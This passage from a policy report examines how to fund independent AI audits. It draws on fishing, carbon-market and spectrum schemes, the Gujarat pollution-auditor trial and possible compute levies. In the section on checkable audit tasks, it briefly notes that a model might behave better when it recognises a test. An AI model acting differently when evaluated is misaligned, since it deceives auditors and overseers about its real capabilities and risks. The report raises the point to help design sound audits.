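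The governments that sell the fishing days receive the money. Boats pay a separate registration fee, and the governments may add other fees for administration. The PNA's chief executive spends these fees as the governments direct and submits an annual budget for their approval. The arrangement doesn't reserve any income from the sale of days for monitoring.

Purse seiners in the tropical Pacific must carry an observer on every trip. The rule was suspended during the pandemic and resumed in January 2023, according to the commission that manages the region's tuna (WCPFC 2025). National programmes place observers on boats that individual states license, and a PNA programme covers boats fishing under a treaty with the US or a regional arrangement. Boat owners have generally paid for observers through charges separate from the price of fishing days.

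The observers also protect the islands' income. A boat that spends a day refuelling doesn't use up a fishing day if the observer's report confirms that it did no fishing. Each false report could cost a state $8,000 or more, so the state has a commercial reason to want honest observers. A government selling compute permits would have a similar reason to check how many chips a developer ran and for how long, but not to check whether the developer had carried out its safety tests.

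### The Faroese auctions

The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom with about 50,000 people, tried auctioning fishing quota and then gave it up. World Fishing reported that an early sale of 20,000 tonnes of mackerel quota brought the treasury €9.7 million, or €485 a tonne. The Faroese government put its 2011 income from such auctions at €13 million, according to Shetland News' *Faroe auctions mackerel quota* (2012).

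In 2016, the Faroese parliament allowed the fisheries minister to auction a small part of the country's quotas as an experiment. Faroese crews earn a share of the value of the catch, and their agreement with the shipowners let the owners deduct the price of fishing permits before calculating that share. The law forbade this deduction for auctioned quota, so the owners bore its full cost. If a catch sold for one million kroner, the quota cost 200,000 and the crew's share was 30 per cent, the crew would get 300,000 kroner instead of 240,000. The shipowners sued and lost in Denmark's supreme court (Højesteret, *Faroese Auction Act was valid and did not involve expropriation*, 2024).

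The Faroese fishing quota auctions had few bidders. FiskerForum's *Faroese quota auction* describes a sale of 1,200 tonnes of Barents Sea quota, mostly for cod, for which only two bidders registered. One company bought all of it for 3.58 million kroner, about €480,000. That company may have valued the fish more, so the result doesn't prove collusion. But Laksa's *Auctions for Quota* found that the trial auctions of 2016 and 2017 raised significant revenue without avoiding collusion or meeting the government's aims. It concluded that a government unwilling to put enough effort into the design might do better not to hold auctions. Any sale of compute to a handful of developers would also risk collusion.

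A reform that the Faroese parliament passed in December 2017 declared that the living resources of Faroese waters belonged to the people and that licences could be transferred only at public auction (Government of the Faroe Islands, 2018). An earlier outline included a resource fee on whatever was not auctioned, so that everyone with access to fish would contribute to public revenue (Government of the Faroe Islands, 2017).

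The People's Party wanted to scrap the auctions within a year. It said most of the industry considered them a big step backwards, according to KVF's *Proposal to axe fish auctions* (2018). Parliament abolished them in December 2019 after a change of government, according to Danielsen's *Fishing for Sustainability* (2020).

Danielsen estimates that the Faroese fleet fishing for mackerel, herring and similar species paid more than one billion kroner (about €134 million) in resource tax, harvest fees and auction fees between 2011 and 2017. Over the same years, it earned more than four billion kroner in resource rent, the profit left after normal returns to labour and capital. The state took about a quarter of that rent. The state's aim was to give the public a share of the wealth, and fisheries inspection had to compete with other public spending for money. In 2017, 77 per cent of Faroese government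 spending went on health, education, research and social services.

### Carbon auctions in the eastern United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market run by a group of eastern US states. The states cap the total carbon dioxide that power plants may emit, and a plant needs one allowance for each short ton (907 kilograms) it emits. About 94 per cent of the allowances in circulation first entered the market through an auction, according to a report on 2025 for RGGI. Companies that need allowances for their own emissions have bought 71 per cent of those sold at auction, and traders and other bidders bought the rest. The auctions had raised $11.42 billion by June 2026 (RGGI, 2026).

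Each state decides how to spend its share. The states spent about $856 million in 2024, with 46 per cent going to energy efficiency and 23 per cent to help with energy bills, according to RGGI's annual spending report (2026). About 4 per cent paid for administration and for RGGI, Inc., a nonprofit that gives the states technical and administrative support, compared with 5.8 per cent since 2008.

The 4 per cent for "administration" covers the overheads of the programmes that receive the money, which can include the staff who process insulation grants. It isn't a monitoring budget, and power plants pay for the instruments that measure their own emissions.

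Some states reserve a fixed share of the proceeds for administration. Connecticut raised $80.2 million from carbon permits in 2024. It divided the first $44.8 million among various programmes by formula and returned the remaining $35.4 million to electricity customers. The state's environment department received 7.5 per cent of the first part, or $3.36 million, for administration. The $44.8 million threshold rises by only 2.5 per cent a year, so a boom in carbon prices hardly changes the department's income, but that income would fall if total proceeds dropped below the threshold. Delaware reserves 10 per cent of all proceeds for administering programmes, so the amount rises and falls in proportion to the proceeds.

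Vermont law requires the state's proceeds from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative to go into a fund for energy efficiency (Vermont Department of Public Service, *2024 Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Annual Report*, 2025). In 2024, the state spent $25,752 of its $9.1 million in proceeds on administration, or less than 0.3 per cent (Vermont Department of Public Service, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative 2024 Annual Report*, 2025).

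### California's separate fee

California also auctions carbon allowances to power companies, factories and fuel suppliers, and raises billions of dollars a year. The proceeds go into its Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, which pays for a high-speed railway, housing, public transport and many other things. Under the Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006, the state charges large emitters and fuel suppliers a separate fee to pay the officials who write and enforce its climate rules.

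As in New Zealand, the approved budget determines the rate. Officials here divide that budget by the emissions the fee covers. To illustrate, a $60 million budget and 400 million tonnes of emissions would give a rate of 15 cents a tonne, and a refinery responsible for two million tonnes would owe $300,000. If the refinery had to buy an allowance for every tonne at $30, it would pay $60 million. A charge for oversight can therefore be small compared with the cost of the permits.

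California was already collecting this fee when it held its first carbon auction in November 2012. A regulator has to write rules, build a registry and check emissions reports before anyone can sensibly buy a permit, so it needs money before the auction proceeds arrive. California initially lent money to its programme and used the fee to repay the loans.

Emitters choose and pay the private verifiers of their emissions reports, and neither the fee nor the auctions changed that. The state accredits the verifiers, restricts conflicts of interest and makes emitters change verifier after six years at most. A government can therefore collect billions from permits while the companies being audited still pay their auditors.

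### Radio spectrum

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies, mainly to mobile phone companies. One auction that ended in early 2021 drew bids of about $81 billion. The Communications Act allows the FCC to keep what it needs from the proceeds to develop and run the auctions, up to an annual limit set by Congress, which was roughly $130 million in the early 2020s. The rest goes to the Treasury, except where Congress has reserved some of it for purposes such as a communications network for the emergency services.

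The money that the FCC keeps pays for designing auctions, running the bidding software and similar work. The FCC funds most of its other activities, including investigating illegal broadcasts, with annual fees on the companies it regulates. These fees came to about $390 million in 2023, and the FCC divides them among industries largely according to how many of its staff work on each.

The separate fees proved useful when Congress let the FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapse in March 2023 and did not restore it until July 2025. Broadcasters and phone companies still owed their annual fees, so the FCC could keep paying its enforcement staff. If those salaries had depended on new licence sales, a dispute in Congress over spectrum could have stopped much of its enforcement work.

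### A payroll that depends on an auction

RGGI's auctions show how much permit income can vary. The figures for December 2008 come from Energy Risk's *RGGI allowances reach $3.38 clearing price*, and those for the last two auctions come from RGGI (2025) and RGGI. The last column shows what a hypothetical monitoring body would receive if it were entitled to 7.5 per cent of each auction's proceeds.

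| Auction | Price per allowance | Allowances sold | Proceeds | 7.5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | $3.38 | 31.5 million | $106.5 million | $8.0 million |
| September 2011 | $1.89 | 7.5 million | $14 million | $1.1 million |
| September 2025 | $22.25 | 15.2 million | $337.7 million | $25.3 million |
| June 2026 | $35.00 | 18.3 million | $642.2 million | $48.2 million |

Suppose the body employs 100 inspectors at $200,000 each, including overheads, so its payroll is $5 million a quarter. In December 2008, it would have had $3 million to spare. In September 2011, it could have paid only about 21 inspectors. If sales had stayed at that level for two years, it would have needed more than $30 million in savings to keep all 100. By June 2026, it would have received almost ten times its payroll.

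In 2011, emissions were well below the cap because of a weak economy and cheap natural gas, so power companies needed few allowances. Fewer than a fifth of those on offer sold, and they went for the *reserve price*, the lowest price the auctioneer will accept. A reserve price stops permits from selling for almost nothing, but it doesn't guarantee that they will sell. It may also be far below the usual price. In June 2026, RGGI's reserve price was $2.69. If every allowance had sold at that price, the auction would have raised $49 million instead of $642 million.

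Prices can also change a lot within a year. RGGI allowances sold for $16.00, $21.03 and $25.75 in three successive auctions in 2024. In March 2026 they sold for $24.99, according to *March RGGI Carbon Tax Jumped 26% in One Year* (2026), a post critical of the scheme on the blog Bacon's Rebellion. The states had held the March price down by releasing 7.8 million extra allowances from a reserve, and three months later the price was 40 per cent higher.

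High prices also carry a political risk, because governments may act to lower them. After the June auction, the states announced that they would consider "targeted measures" to make the scheme more affordable, and contracts for future delivery of allowances fell below $40, according to Carbon Pulse's *RGGI Market*. If the states had then lowered the price, an agency that had hired staff based on the June price might have had to lay them off.

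The need for monitoring doesn't fall when permit prices fall. With compute permits, it could even rise, because a government that raised the cap would lower the price and allow developers to train more systems. Auditors would then have more work and quite possibly less money.

### How often do sales pay for enforcement?

| Scheme | Where the proceeds go | What pays for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific fishing days | The governments that sell them | Separate fees for registration and administration, and charges for observers |
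| Faroese quota | The exchequer | Ordinary public spending |
| RGGI | State programmes, mainly for energy efficiency and bills | In some states, a share of proceeds for administration; plants pay for their own instruments |
| California's carbon market | A fund for climate spending, including a railway | A separate fee on emitters and fuel suppliers |
| US spectrum | Mostly the Treasury | Proceeds for the cost of auctions, annual fees for most other work |

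In two of these five schemes, the law or regulations reserve some of the proceeds for running the scheme or the spending programmes. The FCC's share is for auctions and the RGGI states' share is for administration in general, so neither is a clear case of permit sales paying for enforcement. Three of the five use separate fees. These well-known schemes are not a random sample, and others may work differently, but they don't support the idea that permit sales normally pay for inspectors.

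Governments that don't sell the rights also charge separate fees. Alaska kept its observer fee at the same rate for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Alaska's Fish Watchers Get a Fee Price Adjustment* (2025).

One likely reason is that permit sales can raise far more than monitoring costs, and finance ministries and legislatures want to decide how to use the surplus. A modest oversight fee attracts less competition for the money. It also gives the agency a predictable income, which matters more than a possible windfall when it has inspectors to pay.

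### For and against ring-fencing

*Ring-fencing* means reserving revenue by law for one purpose. Its main advantage for an audit fund is that it makes the fund more credible. Auditors need specialists who could earn more at a developer, and few will leave a secure job for a body whose budget may disappear next year. A fund with its own income can offer longer contracts. Ministers would also find it harder to punish the fund for an embarrassing report, since they would have to change the law to cut its money. Companies may also object less to a charge if they know the government can't use it to cover a shortfall in the general budget.

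The main objection to ring-fencing permit revenue for audits is that spending follows revenue rather than need. Suppose a law gives auditors 5 per cent of permit sales, and good audits cost $20 million a year. If sales reach $1 billion, the auditors get $50 million and will probably spend the extra $30 million. If sales fall to $200 million, they get $10 million and must drop half the work. A legislature could adjust the budget in either case, but ring-fencing is meant to stop it from interfering.

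California's railway shows how much a recipient's income can vary when it depends on permit sales. For about a decade, the railway had a legal right to a quarter of the state's proceeds from carbon allowance auctions. In May 2016, most of the allowances on offer went unsold, and the state raised about $10 million, down from roughly half a billion dollars three months earlier. The railway's share was therefore about $2.5 million. In 2025, the legislature replaced the percentage with a fixed $1 billion a year.

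Ring-fencing may also protect less money than it seems to. If a fund gives auditors $20 million, the government can cut the $20 million it was already giving them, leaving them no better off. Legislatures can also change the law and take the money. By the end of 2024, the RGGI states had moved about $200 million to their general budgets, a little over 2 per cent of everything the auctions had raised. This small share suggests that most of the money stayed with the programmes, even though the states had wide discretion. Ring-fenced money can also sit in an account for years before it pays for any inspections. At the end of 2024, another $2.54 billion of the RGGI money was waiting to be spent, including $752 million from Virginia, which had left the scheme at the end of 2023.

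A fixed sum, paid out of the proceeds before anything else, would work better for auditors than a percentage. If the law gave them the first $20 million of each year's permit sales, their budget would be the same whether sales came to $200 million or $1 billion. They would still need savings or a backup fee in years when hardly anyone bought permits.

It is simpler to charge the fee from the beginning and leave the permit money to the treasury. But somebody has to approve the cost of the work every year. In California the legislature does this, and it can shrink the regulator by approving fewer posts, even though the emitters would pay for them.

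## Do auditors report differently when the audited firm does not pay them?

An audit fund with a secure income is only worth having if its auditors write more accurate reports than auditors whom companies pay. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at a random half of a group of factories. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. But the researchers changed other things at the same time, and pollution is much easier to check than the safety of an AI system. (Dollars in this section are US dollars.)

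### How payment can bend a report

A company that hires its own auditor can influence the report without asking anyone to lie. It can look for an auditor who is likely to reach the conclusion it wants, which is called *opinion shopping*. Suppose five competent auditors would put the chance of some accident at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 per cent. If the company learns their views beforehand and hires the one with the lowest estimate, it will get a sincere estimate of 2 per cent. An auditor drawn at random might also be wrong, but over many audits the estimates would average 5 per cent, and the errors wouldn't systematically favour the company.

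Repeat business gives auditors a reason to file lenient reports that they know are wrong. Suppose an auditor expects $2,000 of future profit from keeping a client, and would lose $20,000 of other business if the regulator caught it filing a false report. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is $1,000, so the auditor profits from filing the false report. A 20 per cent chance raises the expected penalty to $4,000, which is more than the auditor would gain.

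An auditor who files a false report is usually unlikely to be caught, because a favourable report on a dirty factory looks much like one on a clean factory, and somebody has to repeat the measurements to tell them apart. Careful auditors also struggle to compete on price with those who make up results instead of paying for laboratory tests.

### The trial in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced outside audits for the more polluting factories in 1996, because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike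 off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable despite the safeguards. Factories could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), whereas a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably never took the readings they reported. A companion report on the trial with the same title (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) adds that many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't make a profit from accurate work.

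The researchers ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 633 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to need an audit, and randomly put half of them in a treatment group. After they removed those that turned out to be exempt, 233 treatment factories and 240 control factories remained, most of them in textiles. The control factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the treatment factories, the researchers changed four things:

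1. **Assignment.** They drew an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. **Payment.** A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Control factories that reported a price paid 24,000 rupees on average.
3. **Back-checks.** A *back-check* is a repeat of part of an audit by a second party to test the first auditor's report. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
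4. **Accuracy bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely those readings vary, so that they could combine different pollutants. They then averaged the water pollutants and the air pollutants separately, and took the average of the two:

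Score = (average water difference + average air difference) ÷ 2

An auditor whose water readings were 0.4 standard deviations too low and whose air readings were 0.2 too low would score −0.3. A perfect match would score zero, but so would readings that were too high for one pollutant and equally too low for another. The score is therefore better for detecting consistent bias than carelessness.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at control factories. Those results didn't affect anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

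### Fewer false reports, and somewhat less pollution

The control auditors' readings for dust in chimney smoke fell implausibly often just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors put 93 per cent of factories within the limit, and 73 per cent between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks put only 19 per cent in that band and found 59 per cent over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one just below the limit, because it spares the factory a penalty without making it look suspiciously clean.

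The table shows what the trial changed across all pollutants.

| | Control factories | Treatment factories |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often audits showed compliance than back-checks did | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| How far audit readings fell below back-checks, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Some false reporting continued among treatment auditors. They reported dust readings in the narrow band for 39 per cent of factories, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

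Better auditors might have volunteered for the treatment group, which would exaggerate the effect of the reform. But nine of 42 firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked for both groups. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at treatment factories than at control factories. Some of that gap could reflect real differences between the factories. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' readings with back-checks, the improvement was 0.15 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10, so chance is harder to rule out. Still, differences between audit firms can't explain most of the result.

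About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment factories than at control factories. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty control factories. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

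The dirtiest factories cleaned up the most, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power company to cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the factory was less than 50 per cent over. Honest AI audits would also have less effect if nobody acted on bad findings.

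A second experiment raised the average number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at about 480 factories. In preliminary results, citations for violations more than doubled, but costly penalties barely increased and the fall in pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A fund that only bought more AI audits might have a similarly weak effect.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They had no good estimates of what the pollution cost people in Gujarat, so they used the rates China and Colombia charge for pollution.

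### What did payment contribute?

The trial can't isolate the effect of payment because every treatment factory received all the changes at once. The auditors' pay came from a different source and was also nearly twice as high. To test the source alone, researchers would need a group of factories that still chose their auditors, with the same fee and no back-checks, but where the pool paid the auditors.

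Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part of the reform separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If a pool pays but the factory still chooses the auditor, auditors can still win business by being lenient. If someone else chooses the auditor but the fee is too low, auditors can't afford to take the readings. If nobody checks the auditors' work, a factory can bribe whichever auditor it gets.

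The data provide some evidence about the separate effects of the bonuses and back-checks. Treatment auditors reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution once the bonuses began, although something else might have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check reported more accurately at control factories, which were still choosing and paying them. If that effect is real, checking can improve reports even when the audited firm pays the auditor.

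The trial also didn't test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. In their companion report, Duflo and colleagues propose that a permanent scheme charge the factories, citing the principle that polluters should pay. Factories that had to fund the pool might lobby against it or press for a smaller one, which the factories in the trial had no reason to do.

Gujarat revised its audit rules in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the trial, reports that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors. According to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2019), which helped fund the trial, the regulator also acted on the recommendation to set auditors' fees in advance. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, goes further and describes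 central payment for all third-party pollution audits. These rule changes don't by themselves prove that reports stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effects might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### When Beijing's firms started paying

Beijing's pilot carbon market moved in the opposite direction. Firms in the market report their own carbon dioxide emissions, and outside verifiers check the figures against meters, fuel records and bills. The city government assigned and paid the verifiers for emissions from 2012 to 2014. For 2015, firms had to choose and pay their own.

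Payment alone does not seem to determine honesty, as there is little sign that verification got worse in 2015, when firms began paying their verifiers. Among 403 firms, the average gap between reported and verified emissions fell from 17 per cent for 2012 to 4 per cent for 2014, and stayed at 4 per cent for 2015. Fewer than a third of firms changed verifier when they gained the choice, and those that did showed no tendency to pick more lenient ones. In Hubei province, where the government paid in both years, the gap among 63 firms was 6 per cent for 2014 and 5 per cent for 2015.

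A small gap, however, can mean either that the firm counted correctly or that the verifier accepted whatever the firm wrote. Firms were learning, since the average number of reporting errors per firm in Beijing fell from 3.7 to 1.9 between 2012 and 2015. This improvement could have hidden some loss of rigour among verifiers. The data also cover only one year after the change.

Beijing also added new checks in the year it stopped paying. Three experts graded every verification report, and the city paid a different verifier to revisit about a third of the firms. The city found no manipulation. Beijing's experience therefore suggests that back-checks may protect accuracy when firms pay, but it doesn't show that payment by firms is harmless. According to MIT News, the researchers who studied the two markets recommended outside funding for verifiers, at least in the early years, and considered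 government back-checks essential wherever firms pay.

In 2022 China's environment ministry disclosed negligence and fraud by four consultancies that were supposed to assess power companies' emissions data for the national carbon market, according to S&P Global (2022). The charges included forging test reports and making false coal samples, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. These cases show that carbon data can be corrupt even with outside checks, but not how often this happens or whether a different payer would have prevented it.

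### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Most now charge the issuer, which is the company or government borrowing the money. Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings around 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Standard & Poor's had tended to give lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds, and the difference disappeared after it began charging issuers.

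The Standard & Poor's comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of payment than any of the evidence from Gujarat, because the same agency rated the same kind of product before and after the change in who paid. But the change wasn't randomly assigned, and Standard & Poor's may have revised its methods for other reasons. Higher ratings also aren't necessarily less accurate.

Duflo and colleagues summarise two later comparisons that also suggest a conflict of interest. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. However, the agencies' methods may also differ, and investors have their own interests. A fund that already owns a bond may not want it downgraded.

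Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgments than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and disagreements between the teams predicted later downgrades. Both teams depended on the same agency's income, so distance from the client may matter as well as who pays. This would be a reason for an AI auditor to separate the people who negotiate contracts from those who write findings.

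Financial auditing provides less evidence because companies have nearly always paid the auditor. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the country's financial regulator spoke in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require it, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

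South Korea's regulator has long assigned auditors to some companies, which still pay the bill. In the 1990s, companies with assigned auditors tended to make smaller discretionary adjustments to their reported profits than companies that chose their own, which suggests stricter auditing. But the regulator often assigned auditors to companies in financial trouble, so the two groups weren't alike, and the size of these adjustments is only a rough measure of honesty. The Korean evidence supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company, but it is little help in deciding who should pay, because the companies paid in both groups.

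| Case | What changed or differed | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Choice, payer, fee, back-checks and bonuses | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance | The changes came as a package |
| Beijing | Firms began to choose and pay, and the city added back-checks | No visible loss of accuracy | One year of data, and no direct measure of the truth |
| Standard & Poor's | Issuers replaced investors as payers | Ratings rose to match Moody's | Not a randomised change |
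| South Korea | The regulator chose some auditors, and companies still paid | Smaller adjustments to profits | Companies with assigned auditors were often in trouble |

On this evidence, being paid by the audited company probably biases auditors' reports, especially when the company also chooses the auditor and nobody repeats the work. It is much less clear that changing who pays would be enough to prevent this, or that it would help much where checks are already good.

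### Which AI audit tasks can someone check?

Gujarat's back-checks worked because the auditor and the engineering college measured the same thing with the same equipment. Their readings could differ a little because a factory's emissions change from week to week, but a large and consistent gap was good evidence that the auditor was wrong. Only some parts of an AI audit can be checked this way.

| Audit task | How a second auditor could check it | What could still go wrong |
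|---|---|---|
| Reporting a model's score on a hacking test | Rerun the test on the same version of the model | The test may be a poor measure of real hacking |
| Confirming that a filter against weapons questions is on | Inspect the settings and send forbidden questions without warning | The developer may switch it off later |
| Verifying the compute used in a training run | Recalculate it from logs and electricity records | Some records may be missing |
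| Deciding that a model can't do something dangerous | Give another team time to make it succeed | Both teams may miss the right method |
| Judging whether managers listen to safety staff | Reread the records and repeat the interviews | Staff may be afraid to talk, or rehearse their answers |
| Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Ask for a second opinion | Disagreement doesn't reveal who is right |

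Even a simple rerun needs some statistics, because AI models often respond differently to the same question. Suppose the first auditor reports that a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts at a task, and the second reports 37 of 100. The standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points, so the seven-point gap could easily be chance. With the same success rates over 1,000 attempts per auditor, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, and the gap would be hard to explain by chance. The developer would also have to preserve the exact model, software and settings, or the second auditor would be testing something else.

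A claim that a model can't do something is harder to check. A second team can refute the claim by getting the model to design a working cyberattack, for example, but if the team fails, it has shown only that it didn't find a way in the time available. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test, in which case both auditors could get the same wrong answer. In Gujarat, factories knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, but they didn't know when to expect the back-checks. Surprise checks are harder to run on a model that can recognise a test from its content.

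Whether a risk is acceptable depends on a forecast and on how much danger people ought to tolerate in return for the benefits, so auditors can't settle it by measurement. Experience won't quickly show whose forecast is right. Suppose one auditor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 5 per cent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent if the first is right and 60 per cent if the second is. Ten such years would therefore be only slight evidence for the first auditor's forecast, and no fund could wait that long to decide whom to pay.

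A bonus for matching a second auditor's result encourages honesty when both are measuring smoke, but it could do harm when they are judging risk, because it encourages them to guess what their colleagues will say. An auditor who alone had noticed a serious danger would lose money by reporting it. A fund could pay bonuses for accurate test results and compute figures, and flat fees for judgments about risk.

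### Accurate answers to the wrong question

Paying auditors independently doesn't ensure that they test the right things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body that regularly tests facial recognition systems, didn't depend on fees from a company that could choose a more lenient tester. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the institute nevertheless went years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. After outside researchers drew attention to the problem, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. A back-check that repeated the institute's original tests would also have missed this.

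A company can also use a favourable result on one question to distract from another. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation. Raji and colleagues point out that this didn't answer the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected images of people's faces. They found that nearly all the audit systems they surveyed in other industries had specific standards for what auditors must check. Auditors in Gujarat knew what counted as a failure because the law set a limit for each pollutant, but many AI risks have no such limit yet.

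The AI industry also has far fewer firms than the trial had factories. With 233 factories and dozens of audit firms, random assignment made it hard for any factory to get the auditor it wanted. With five developers and three capable auditors, each developer would have a one in three chance of drawing its favourite, and might meet the same people again the following year. AI auditors also need more time to learn how a company works than someone who visits a factory for a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work, but these would give auditors more time to become friendly with the people they audit.

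Reputation might matter more in AI, since a few well-known auditors would have more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution consultancy. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market can give auditors better incentives, but note that in the US it hasn't reliably kept the quality of reporting high without regulatory oversight. An auditor's reputation also suffers only if somebody discovers the mistake. Another team can expose a misreported test score by rerunning the test, but it may take years to discover that an auditor understated a catastrophic risk.

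Independent choice of auditors matters most for judgments that nobody can check afterwards. A developer who wants a favourable view of an unmeasurable risk can probably find an expert who sincerely holds it. This would be much harder if a fund chose the auditor, but the Gujarat trial can't show how much more accurate the judgments would be, because its auditors always knew that someone might repeat their pollution measurements.

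## What could a compute levy be charged on, and how much would it raise?

Unlike the trial in Gujarat, a permanent fund for AI audits would need a compulsory charge, and the law would have to define the *charge base*, the quantity to which the rate applies. Raising enough money looks easy. A levy of less than 0.03 per cent on what four technology companies plan to invest in 2026 would bring in $200 million. Choosing the base is harder, because each candidate misses some of the companies or activities that most need an audit. (Dollars in this section are US dollars.)

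### Taxing AI to pay for its oversight

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to share AI's costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for oversight. The design of the tax depends on the reason. A tax meant to discourage harm should fall on the harmful activity at a rate close to the cost of the harm, which is often unknown. A tax that pays for oversight only has to raise the budget, so it can fall on something that indicates how much work the overseers have, such as training compute. Faivre and Cen advise setting the rate of such a tax as low as the purpose allows.

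AI oversight in the US depends on money that Congress approves each year. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI, the government institute that tests AI models. The agency that houses it requested $73 million for its AI work in 2027. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI industry would be a steadier source, provided the law reserves the revenue for oversight. They see a precedent in the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. They thank the office of Elizabeth Warren, a senator who has called for an AI tax, for comments on the paper, but they also set out the objections at length.

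Faivre and Cen don't recommend a particular base. Neither does *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a list from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Of its 34 taxes, ten relate to data centres, ten to AI companies and their products, four to automation, three to data and two to chips. The other five are general tax reforms. Many of the 34 would be strange ways to pay for audits, such as a layoff tax, which would charge employers who have never trained a model. Training operations and chip-hours don't appear in any of the headings, though a tax on cloud computing would come close to charging for chip-hours.

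A levy on profits would raise nothing from three of the developers it is most important to audit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. The Cato Institute (2026) does point out that a tax on profits does less damage than a tax on receipts, because it falls on what remains after a company has paid its costs.

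### Six possible bases

The table compares six bases. *Tokens* are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Developers commonly charge customers per token.

| Charge base | Who pays | Who already holds the records | How to avoid it | How well it tracks the need for audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Developers | Developers, and in part their cloud providers | Split a run, relabel training as use, or train on another model's answers | Well for new abilities, badly for how people use the model |
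| Chips bought | Whoever buys the chips, often a cloud provider | Chipmakers, distributors and customs | Buy through a foreign subsidiary, or rent | Roughly, and only in the year of purchase |
| Chip-hours | Developers, directly or through their cloud bills | Cloud providers for rented chips, developers for their own | Under-report use of their own chips, or compute abroad | Well for the scale of activity, including internal use |
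| Data-centre power or receipts | Data-centre operators | Electricity companies for power, accountants for receipts | Generate power on site, undercharge a sister company, or build abroad | Loosely, since data centres do much besides advanced AI |
| Tokens sold | Developers, who may pass the cost on | Developers' billing systems | Miscount tokens, or run a model in-house | Badly for unreleased models |
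| Spending on AI development | Developers | Their accountants and, in part, the tax authorities | Book staff and chips under another heading | Fairly well, though high salaries raise the bill without raising the risk |

Chip purchases are easy to trace because few companies make advanced chips and every sale leaves an invoice. But a levy on purchases raises money only once per chip. A developer that bought all its chips in 2026 would pay nothing in 2027, even if it used them to train its most dangerous model that year.

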